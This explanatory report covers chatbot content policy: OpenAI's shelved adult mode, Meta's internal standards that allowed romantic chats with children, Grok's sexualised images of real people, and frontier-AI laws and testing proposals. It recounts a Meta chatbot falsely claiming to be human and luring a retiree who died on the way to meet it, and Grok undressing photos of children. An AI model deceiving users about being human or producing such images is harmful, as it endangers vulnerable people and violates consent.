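In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults from December. Critics immediately asked how OpenAI would keep children out. According to Fortune (2025), the company replied that it was building an age classifier and would give adults ways to prove their age. OpenAI kept the plan despite the public reaction, but moved the launch to early 2026.

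At a meeting in January, OpenAI's advisers on wellbeing unanimously opposed ChatGPT's adult mode, warning that it could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the protections. One said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder reports that OpenAI had already told the advisers it would go ahead despite their concerns.

In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch of the adult mode again. It said it wanted to work on other products first, and also cited technical problems and internal concerns. Later that month, it shelved the plan indefinitely, the same week it decided to close its video generator, Sora, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026). The adult mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

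OpenAI probably shelved ChatGPT's adult mode for business reasons. According to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, the Financial Times reported from anonymous sources that criticism from investors and resistance within the company were decisive. Altman had suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, but investors seem to have thought the risk too great for the likely return. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) also partly credits the advisers, although the company had earlier been willing to overrule them.

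The classifier's errors mattered too, but perhaps mainly because they made a scandal more likely. If errors had been the only obstacle, OpenAI could have required everyone who wanted adult mode to give Persona a selfie or an identity document. That would have kept out most of the minors the classifier missed, though it would also have put off many adults. OpenAI also struggled to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of abuse.

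### The case for looser rules

Altman defended the adult mode by writing that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world". On this view, adults are entitled to decide what they read and whom they talk to, and a company shouldn't restrict hundreds of millions of them because a few might be harmed. Adults whom ChatGPT refuses can also turn to chatbots with looser rules, such as xAI's Grok. OpenAI's staff similarly disagreed in 2020 over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to let people create chatbot companions. Some thought it too risky for vulnerable users, while others said adults should be free to use it. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

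Elgan takes the opposite view, arguing that ChatGPT for Teens proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses not to for adults. A defender could answer that adults may reasonably want some of those features, but this argument is stronger for erotica, which people ask for, than for flattery, which they may not notice.

Privacy is a reason for OpenAI to check fewer ages and read fewer conversations. People tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else, and some might stop if they thought an employee would read their messages or the police might come. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police because it wanted to respect users' privacy. A strict age threshold also makes more adults choose between showing their face or identity document to another company and using the teenage version of ChatGPT.

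Refusing to talk can also do harm, because someone who confides suicidal thoughts may take the refusal as another rejection. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 tailored its advice to the person's condition, whereas a generic response would only recommend a crisis line. If a model can do that reliably, continuing the conversation may be safer than ending it.

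Among other things, the Raine family wants ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when the user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). They aren't asking OpenAI to stop it from discussing suicidal feelings altogether. Even this narrower rule could cut off someone who mentions a method while asking for help. But Vasan also found that GPT-5 couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation, and Adam Raine's conversations went on for months.

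## Meta AI and Grok: looser content rules and paid access

OpenAI shelved its plan to let ChatGPT write erotica, but Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI both released chatbots that produced romantic or sexual content involving minors. A badly set threshold was not the main problem in either case. A classifier trained on a company's own rules learns to allow whatever those rules allow, so a loose rule weakens the classifier before anyone sets a threshold.

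### What Meta's chatbot standards allowed

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots, which were open to users aged 13 and over. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters story reprinted by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. They also allowed it to praise a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

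Other passages allowed the chatbots to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or to publish a false story about a living person if they added a disclaimer. The document said that its rules did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers.

Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. Stone, the Meta spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and said that its policies prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that the company had enforced this prohibition inconsistently.

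Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The document runs to more than 200 pages, so some of them may not have read the passages in question. But whoever wrote the rule about children under 13 had thought about where to draw the line, so the passages were probably not a simple mistake.

A rule like this also keeps the problem out of the company's own measurements. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations with minors are romantic, and a classifier follows the standards perfectly. It flags none of the 100, and an audit against the same standards finds no mistakes. Once the company deletes the rule, the same classifier misses all 100. Meta had a similar problem with the scam ads that police in Singapore reported, most of which broke only the spirit of its policy.

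### What Meta kept

Horwitz (2025) reports in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that Meta did not change the rules that let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic role play with adults. Meta's standards also did not bar a chatbot from telling users it was a real person or proposing to meet them.

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former cook who had suffered a stroke, died in March 2025 after one such conversation. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" had assured him it was real and given him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there. Meta declined to comment on his death. Four months later, Horwitz found that the chatbot was still suggesting dates and claiming to be real.

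Better age checks would not have protected Wongbandue, who was an adult, but a rule against chatbots claiming to be human might have. Such a rule would probably have made little difference to other adults, since people who enjoy role play with a chatbot generally know that it is not human. Meta showed a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen.

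### Zuckerberg's reported complaint

Two people familiar with meetings in 2024 told Horwitz that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously. They said he was unhappy that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this. Current and former employees also told Horwitz that the standards reflected the company's emphasis on getting people to use the chatbots more.

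The accounts are anonymous and don't connect Zuckerberg to the passage about children. The complaint could also have been fair, because a chatbot that refuses harmless requests is dull and less useful. But usage figures quickly show when a chatbot is boring and may never show the harm from a romantic one. Managers who hear their chief executive complain only that the chatbot is boring will tend to loosen restrictions further than he might have asked.

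Futurism reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg personally oversaw a loosening of the restrictions. *Meta's AI chatbots were happy to make things sexual* (Nusca, 2025) says Meta changed its chatbots that month after a news report that they would hold sexual conversations. Yet Meta kept its written rule allowing romantic conversations with children until Reuters asked about it in August.

### The New Mexico case

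More evidence came from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who accused Meta of failing to protect children from sexual material and propositions. Internal documents from the case, made public in January 2026, indicate that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned could have sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

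The documents don't suggest that Zuckerberg wanted such conversations. He opposed "explicit" chats with minors but also rejected parental controls, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* reported that Stone called the state's account inaccurate and said it relied on selective information.

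If the state's account is right, the decision on parental controls is more revealing than the complaint about boring chatbots, because a stricter filter spoils some harmless conversations for everyone, while an off switch affects only families who choose to use it. Meta's main loss would have been those children's use of its chatbots.

In March 2026, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that the company knowingly damaged children's mental health and hid what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its services. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered new safeguards, including restrictions on AI chatbots and a 90-hour monthly limit for users under 18 (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The order sets no deadline and covers only children in New Mexico. Meta said it would appeal.

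The two sums come to $942 million. Meta's profit in 2025 was about $60 billion, and investors seemed unconcerned by the judgments, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). At that rate, Meta makes $942 million in profit in less than six days. The case concerned Facebook and Instagram as a whole, so the verdict doesn't establish that the state was right about the chatbots.

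The changes the court ordered could matter more than the money. Before the ruling, Meta said in a court filing that it would have to withdraw from New Mexico if the court required it to verify ages, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). Torrez replied that the obstacle was Meta's unwillingness, not the technology. Biedscheid ordered better age checks but did not restrict features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, because Meta's competitors use them too and restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage.

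In *Lessons from New Mexico*, Calvert (2026) objects to judges using public nuisance law to redesign services that carry speech. A legislature could at least impose the same rule on Meta's competitors, which would remove Biedscheid's stated reason for holding back.

### Grok's images of real people

Meta's standards were stricter than xAI's practice on sexualized images of real people. They required chatbots to refuse requests for nude images of Taylor Swift, and suggested answering a request for a topless image with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, could get xAI's chatbot Grok to undress real people, including children, by giving it a photo and a short instruction.

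*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, or 28 to 42 million for each person on the team. Software does most of the blocking, but people have to decide what it should block and check that it does.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted on X. The figure for children is therefore based on about 100 images, and chance alone could make it about 20% too high or too low. Misjudging whether someone in a picture is under 18 could add to the error.

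### The paywall and the restrictions that followed

X first responded by warning users at the start of January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*.

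On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images through Grok's account on the network. Free users could still make images in the separate Grok app. X argued that the limit would help it hold people who broke the law or its rules accountable. The office of Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, objected that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. The European Commission said it didn't want to see such images, whether or not the user had paid.

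Less than a week later, X said Grok's account could no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Ofcom called the change a "welcome development" on 15 January but kept its investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

The new restrictions did not work reliably. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users stated that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A threshold that gives some users the benefit of the doubt can't explain this. Such a threshold might be reasonable when the system has only a photo from which to infer consent, but these users had said there was none.

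### What charging for access changes

Subscribers provide payment details, which makes offenders easier to trace. Tracing became more useful in Britain on 6 February, when creating or requesting such an image became a crime, as sharing one already was. But tracing helps only after the image exists, and the prospect of being traced deters people only if they expect X to act on the information it holds.

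A paid account is also weak evidence of who someone is. The European Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 over its blue checkmarks, which users get by subscribing. Regulators said the checkmarks involved "deceptive design practices" and could expose people to scams (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X is challenging the fine in court with US government support. The police could still ask X for a subscriber's payment records, even if other users can't rely on the badge.

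The paywall must also have reduced the number of images made through Grok's account, since most people don't subscribe. How much depends on which users subscribe. For example, if 1,000 people were making sexualised images and only 50 of them had or bought a subscription at $8 a month, the other 950 could no longer make them through the account.

| | People making the images | Images per person | Total images | Monthly income from these people |
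|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free for everyone | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | $0 |
| Subscribers only, if typical users pay | 50 | 10 | 500 | $400 |
| Subscribers only, if the heaviest users pay | 50 | 40 | 2,000 | $400 |

The number of images falls by 95% if the subscribers are typical users and by 80% if they are the heaviest users, who have the most reason to pay. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate covers only the days before the paywall, so it can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

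The last column shows the drawback. Blocking these images would have cost the company no subscription income while the feature was free, but now it puts up to $400 a month at risk. If harmful and harmless users pay the same fee, the company's best threshold for banning a user is *R*/*sH*, as it was for Match's emails, so doubling the income from each user doubles the threshold. The paywall resembles Meta's practice of charging suspected scammers more, except that X charged every user of the feature the same fee.

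X restricted its own subscribers within a week, which is evidence against the view that it wanted to profit from these images. But by then Ofcom had opened a formal investigation that could end in a fine of 10% of worldwide revenue, and X may have decided that this risk outweighed any revenue from the images.

The financial motive may also lie outside subscriptions. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed Grok's safeguards, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. She cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. The suspicion is unproven, but if it is correct, X gained from the attention even when the images were free.

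### The investigations in late 2026

Ofcom's investigation began on 12 January and was still open in the autumn. Ofcom had found that some accounts could view pornography on X without proving their age, though this was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault, and on 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding and planned another update before the end of the year.

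British law limits what Ofcom can do about the separate Grok app. The Online Safety Act covers illegal images that people share on X, but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. Ofcom (2026) therefore said in February that it could not investigate whether the app created illegal images. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation of X and xAI, which covers whether Grok had adequate safeguards.

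Ofcom has looked for evidence that doesn't depend on X. It announced an audit for February and March in which its researchers would test Grok through accounts Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Such a test can show how often Grok complies with harmful requests, but not how many such requests real users make.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later. xAI also faces private lawsuits. Vergnolle cites accusations that the company trained Grok on images of child sexual abuse and failed to adopt the industry's standard safeguards.

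The European Commission opened its case on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, but if a platform can choose which of its products to assess, it can leave out the one that most needs a safeguard. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item" on the grounds that its controls were managing it.

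An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week Vergnolle's article appeared. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules when it has yet to enforce the old ones. But the ban may be easier to enforce, much as Taiwan's rule on unverified advertisers was. A regulator can test whether an AI system undresses people in photos without first showing which risks the company should have foreseen.

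## Laws and company commitments that bear on AI labs' thresholds

Laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models, mostly let each lab write its own standard, unlike the EU's ban on nudification tools. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-model laws since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models. These laws could make labs stricter by raising the cost of missing a harmful request, by giving someone outside the lab a say in the threshold, or by letting outsiders see how well the classifiers work.

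### How California lets labs set the standard

California's law, SB 53, places most of its duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires each to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways. These include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a cyberattack that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore has little bearing on ChatGPT's age classifier or Grok's image filters.

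The framework has to describe the levels of ability at which the lab thinks a model could become dangerous. These thresholds are separate from the scores at which a classifier blocks a request, though the lab chooses both. The lab must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and justify it, but it can change a classifier's threshold without telling anyone unless the framework specifies that threshold.

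This gives labs a reason to be vague. A lab that promised to miss no more than one dangerous biology request in 1,000 would break the law if it loosened its classifier and missed five, but it would probably still comply if it had promised only "appropriate safeguards". California may yet require more precision. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces in implementing the law.

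### No law requires labs to publish error rates

None of these laws requires a lab to publish or justify how often its classifiers block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. In California, a large lab must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Including error rates is optional, and the lab can redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety.

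SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The ban makes any error rate a lab publishes more believable, but it gives the lab's lawyers a reason to advise against publishing one.

Safety incident reports will give the public little information. Labs must report critical incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but most kinds count only if someone has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has caused harm. A jailbreak that researchers find before anyone misuses it doesn't qualify. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

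New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have nearly the same definitions and requirements as California's law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, so New York may be the state best placed to require more.

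The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Unlike California's law, it has developers disclose information directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The European Commission can also demand documents and test models itself, so it could obtain or measure a classifier's error rates without the public seeing them.

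| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the classifier's threshold | The lab | The lab | The lab | The lab, subject to the Commission's review |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Must publish classifier error rates | No | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

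### What the fines add to the cost of a mistake

Legislators reduced the fines in California and New York. An earlier version of California's bill set a maximum fine of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York cut both of its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

OpenAI reportedly earned about $13 billion in 2025. If a looser classifier raised its sales by 1%, it would bring in another $130 million a year. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so the state would have to impose it 130 times a year to cancel out the extra revenue. The EU's maximum fine would be about $390 million, so a lab that thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of paying it would do better to keep the stricter classifier.

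The fines are also poorly suited to making labs pay for the harmful requests they miss. California can fine a lab for breaking its own framework, failing to report an incident or misleading the public, so a lab that followed a weak framework could owe nothing after a resulting catastrophe. Even a $1 million fine after a disaster that caused $1 billion in damage would raise the share of the damage the lab pays for by only 0.1 percentage points.

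SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm that others do with their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. It leaves other laws in place, so victims could still try to sue for negligence. The Illinois and New York acts expressly bar private suits brought under them, the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. For now, ordinary lawsuits and sudden government action, such as the June suspension of Fable 5, are probably bigger risks for labs than fines under the state laws.

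### Illinois's audits

Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its most distinctive requirement, a yearly audit by an independent third party, starts a year later. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The lab must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. An earlier draft of California's bill would have required audits from 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly.

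The auditor checks whether the lab has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. An audit could expose a lab that promised to test its classifiers every month and didn't. But an auditor would have little reason to object to a lab that faithfully followed a lax framework, since the law doesn't limit how many dangerous requests a classifier may miss.

The lab also hires the auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the reforms. A ban on financial conflicts can stop an auditor from owning shares in the lab, but the auditor still has a reason to be lenient if it wants the lab's business next year. Publishing the report helps only if someone can check it. In Gujarat, independent staff repeated some of the auditors' measurements. Illinois could similarly have another evaluator retest a sample of the lab's classifiers.

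### Protection for employees who report problems

Much of the evidence about Meta's thresholds came from internal documents, and employees at U.S. Bank knew for years that its alert caps were too low. If the law protects employees who report problems, the public could therefore learn more about a lab's classifiers from them than from the reports the lab has to publish.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Labs may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large labs must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report,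 and inform directors each quarter.

These protections have large gaps:

- They don't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill. Contractors helped to build and train Meta's chatbots, so they can be well placed to notice a bad rule.
- They cover reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.
- An employee who learns that managers loosened a classifier to increase sales may not be able to show that this created a catastrophic risk. If the framework is vague, it may not be a violation either.

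Other California law can protect employees outside this group who report violations. Illinois also requires an anonymous channel, while New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Anthropic says it has an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its voluntary safety policy, along with other ways to raise concerns.

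### Promises that depend on competitors

Labs made safety commitments before any of these laws existed, and some contain an exception for competition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and determine that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

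The reasoning behind such a clause fits the formula for a threshold. Suppose that wrongly refusing a request costs $1 and answering a harmful one does $99 of harm. A lab that bears all the harm should then block requests that have at least a 1% chance of being harmful. If a rival releases a model that would give nine out of ten attackers the same help, refusing a harmful request prevents only about $10 of harm on average, and the best threshold rises to about 9%. Commercial pressure also raises the threshold, because customers who dislike being blocked can now switch to the rival.

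The weakness of this argument is that every lab can use it. If two labs have equally strict classifiers and one loosens its own, the other can argue that its refusals now achieve less and use that to justify loosening too. The first lab can then make the same argument. Both may end up with looser classifiers than either would have chosen if the other had stayed strict. The lab that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether its rival's are comparable, even though it has a financial interest in the answer.

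OpenAI's promise to announce an adjustment therefore matters. If a lab includes a clause like this in the framework it publishes under SB 53, using the clause may not count as changing the framework. The lab might then have no legal duty to publish a justification beyond what the clause promises. But if it broke that promise, California could fine it for failing to follow its own framework.

#### Anthropic's change in February 2026

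The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The change probably had no consequences under SB 53, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. Its framework for SB 53 is a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. Separating the two makes practical sense, because a company might promise less if the state could fine it for every ambitious goal it missed. But it also means that the law doesn't enforce the promises that may matter most.

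Critics took the change as a sign that Anthropic drops its commitments under competitive pressure. The Next Web reported that the Center for AI Safety organised a statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and that the organisers cited the dropped commitments. A company is most tempted to withdraw a promise to pause when pausing is expensive, which is also when the promise is most valuable.

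Anthropic can point out that it has since held back new models and delayed training without any commitment to do so. Amodei also argues that competition can make labs safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when new employees join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but it fits Schneider and colleagues' finding that employers have to pay more for work people consider immoral. Hiring pressure works best for practices that job candidates can see, which don't include unpublished classifier thresholds.

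### What government testers already examine

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute have examined labs' safeguards more closely than anyone could from published reports. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave both agencies several early versions of its classifiers and has continued to give them newer ones. The agencies could also use models with the safeguards partly or completely removed, read internal documents on how the safeguards worked, and see the classifiers' scores.

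The testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after Anthropic released its models. One of these led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing the fault. The testers could refine their attacks more easily when they saw the scores, so a lab has good reason to share scores with trusted testers but not with everyone.

These tests show whether skilled attackers can get past a classifier. They reveal less about the threshold because they don't measure how many ordinary harmful requests the classifier misses or how many honest customers it blocks. The testers could estimate both if the lab also gave them a large, representative sample of requests.

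The arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic doesn't say in its account who decides what the agencies may publish. The public learned from Anthropic about these results and, later, about the British institute's progress towards a jailbreak of Fable 5. A lab that can stop cooperating has considerable influence over its testers even if it can't formally veto what they publish.

### Proposals for mandatory testing

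In June 2026, Amodei proposed making such tests compulsory. Anthropic had supported transparency laws while the risks were uncertain, but Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that those laws are no longer enough. He compares AI models to aeroplanes, which regulators can ground if they don't meet safety standards. Under his plan, government agencies or authorised private organisations would test powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

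Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed proposal alongside the essay, in which fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. Whistleblower protections would cover contractors, and evaluators could publish their own reviews with confidential information removed. To stop labs from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and a common fund could pay them. Random assignment and the common fund resemble the Gujarat reforms, but both are optional, and in the basic version the lab would still hire its own evaluator.

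The proposal would also require a new public report when a lab releases a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. This requirement comes closer than any of the state laws to making a lab justify a looser threshold. But it applies when a lab deploys a model, so it might not cover a change to the classifiers of a model already on sale, such as Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards. The proposal also doesn't specifically require labs to report error rates.

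In November, Amodei added that the government should be able to block the training and internal use of dangerous models as well as their release (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He also wants the law to require frontier labs to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices and risk controls. Anthropic has already begun working with some. An embedded evaluator could see who asked for a threshold to change and what reasons they gave, but only with access to commercial discussions as well as the safety team's tests. At Meta, this information became public only through leaked documents.

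A power to block releases changes the lab's calculation more than a small fine does, because a lab with an inadequate classifier could lose all sales of a new model. But the effect depends on how well the agency uses that power. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, criticises a different plan that would require CAISI to test each model but not let it block any, and would let developers go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Under that plan, if CAISI had too few staff, models would reach the public unchecked, much as U.S. Bank's alerts went uninvestigated.

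### Whether strict rules favour large companies

Anthropic would benefit if costly rules kept out new competitors. When Amodei published his June essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, later called the November plan "regulatory capture".

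Anthropic's June proposal exempts small companies. It covers only developers that train models with more than a certain amount of computing power and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The objection that compliance costs weigh more on smaller companies is stronger for those just above the revenue threshold. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only about 0.15% for OpenAI. Fines that scale with revenue would not offset this difference, because a company that obeys the rules pays for compliance but pays no fines.

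Amodei answers that voluntary restraint can't protect the public if even one company defects. This is a good argument for binding every lab that can build a dangerous model, whatever its size, but it is hard to reconcile with an exemption based on revenue and spending. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may eventually pose significant catastrophic risks too, and that the state may then need further laws.
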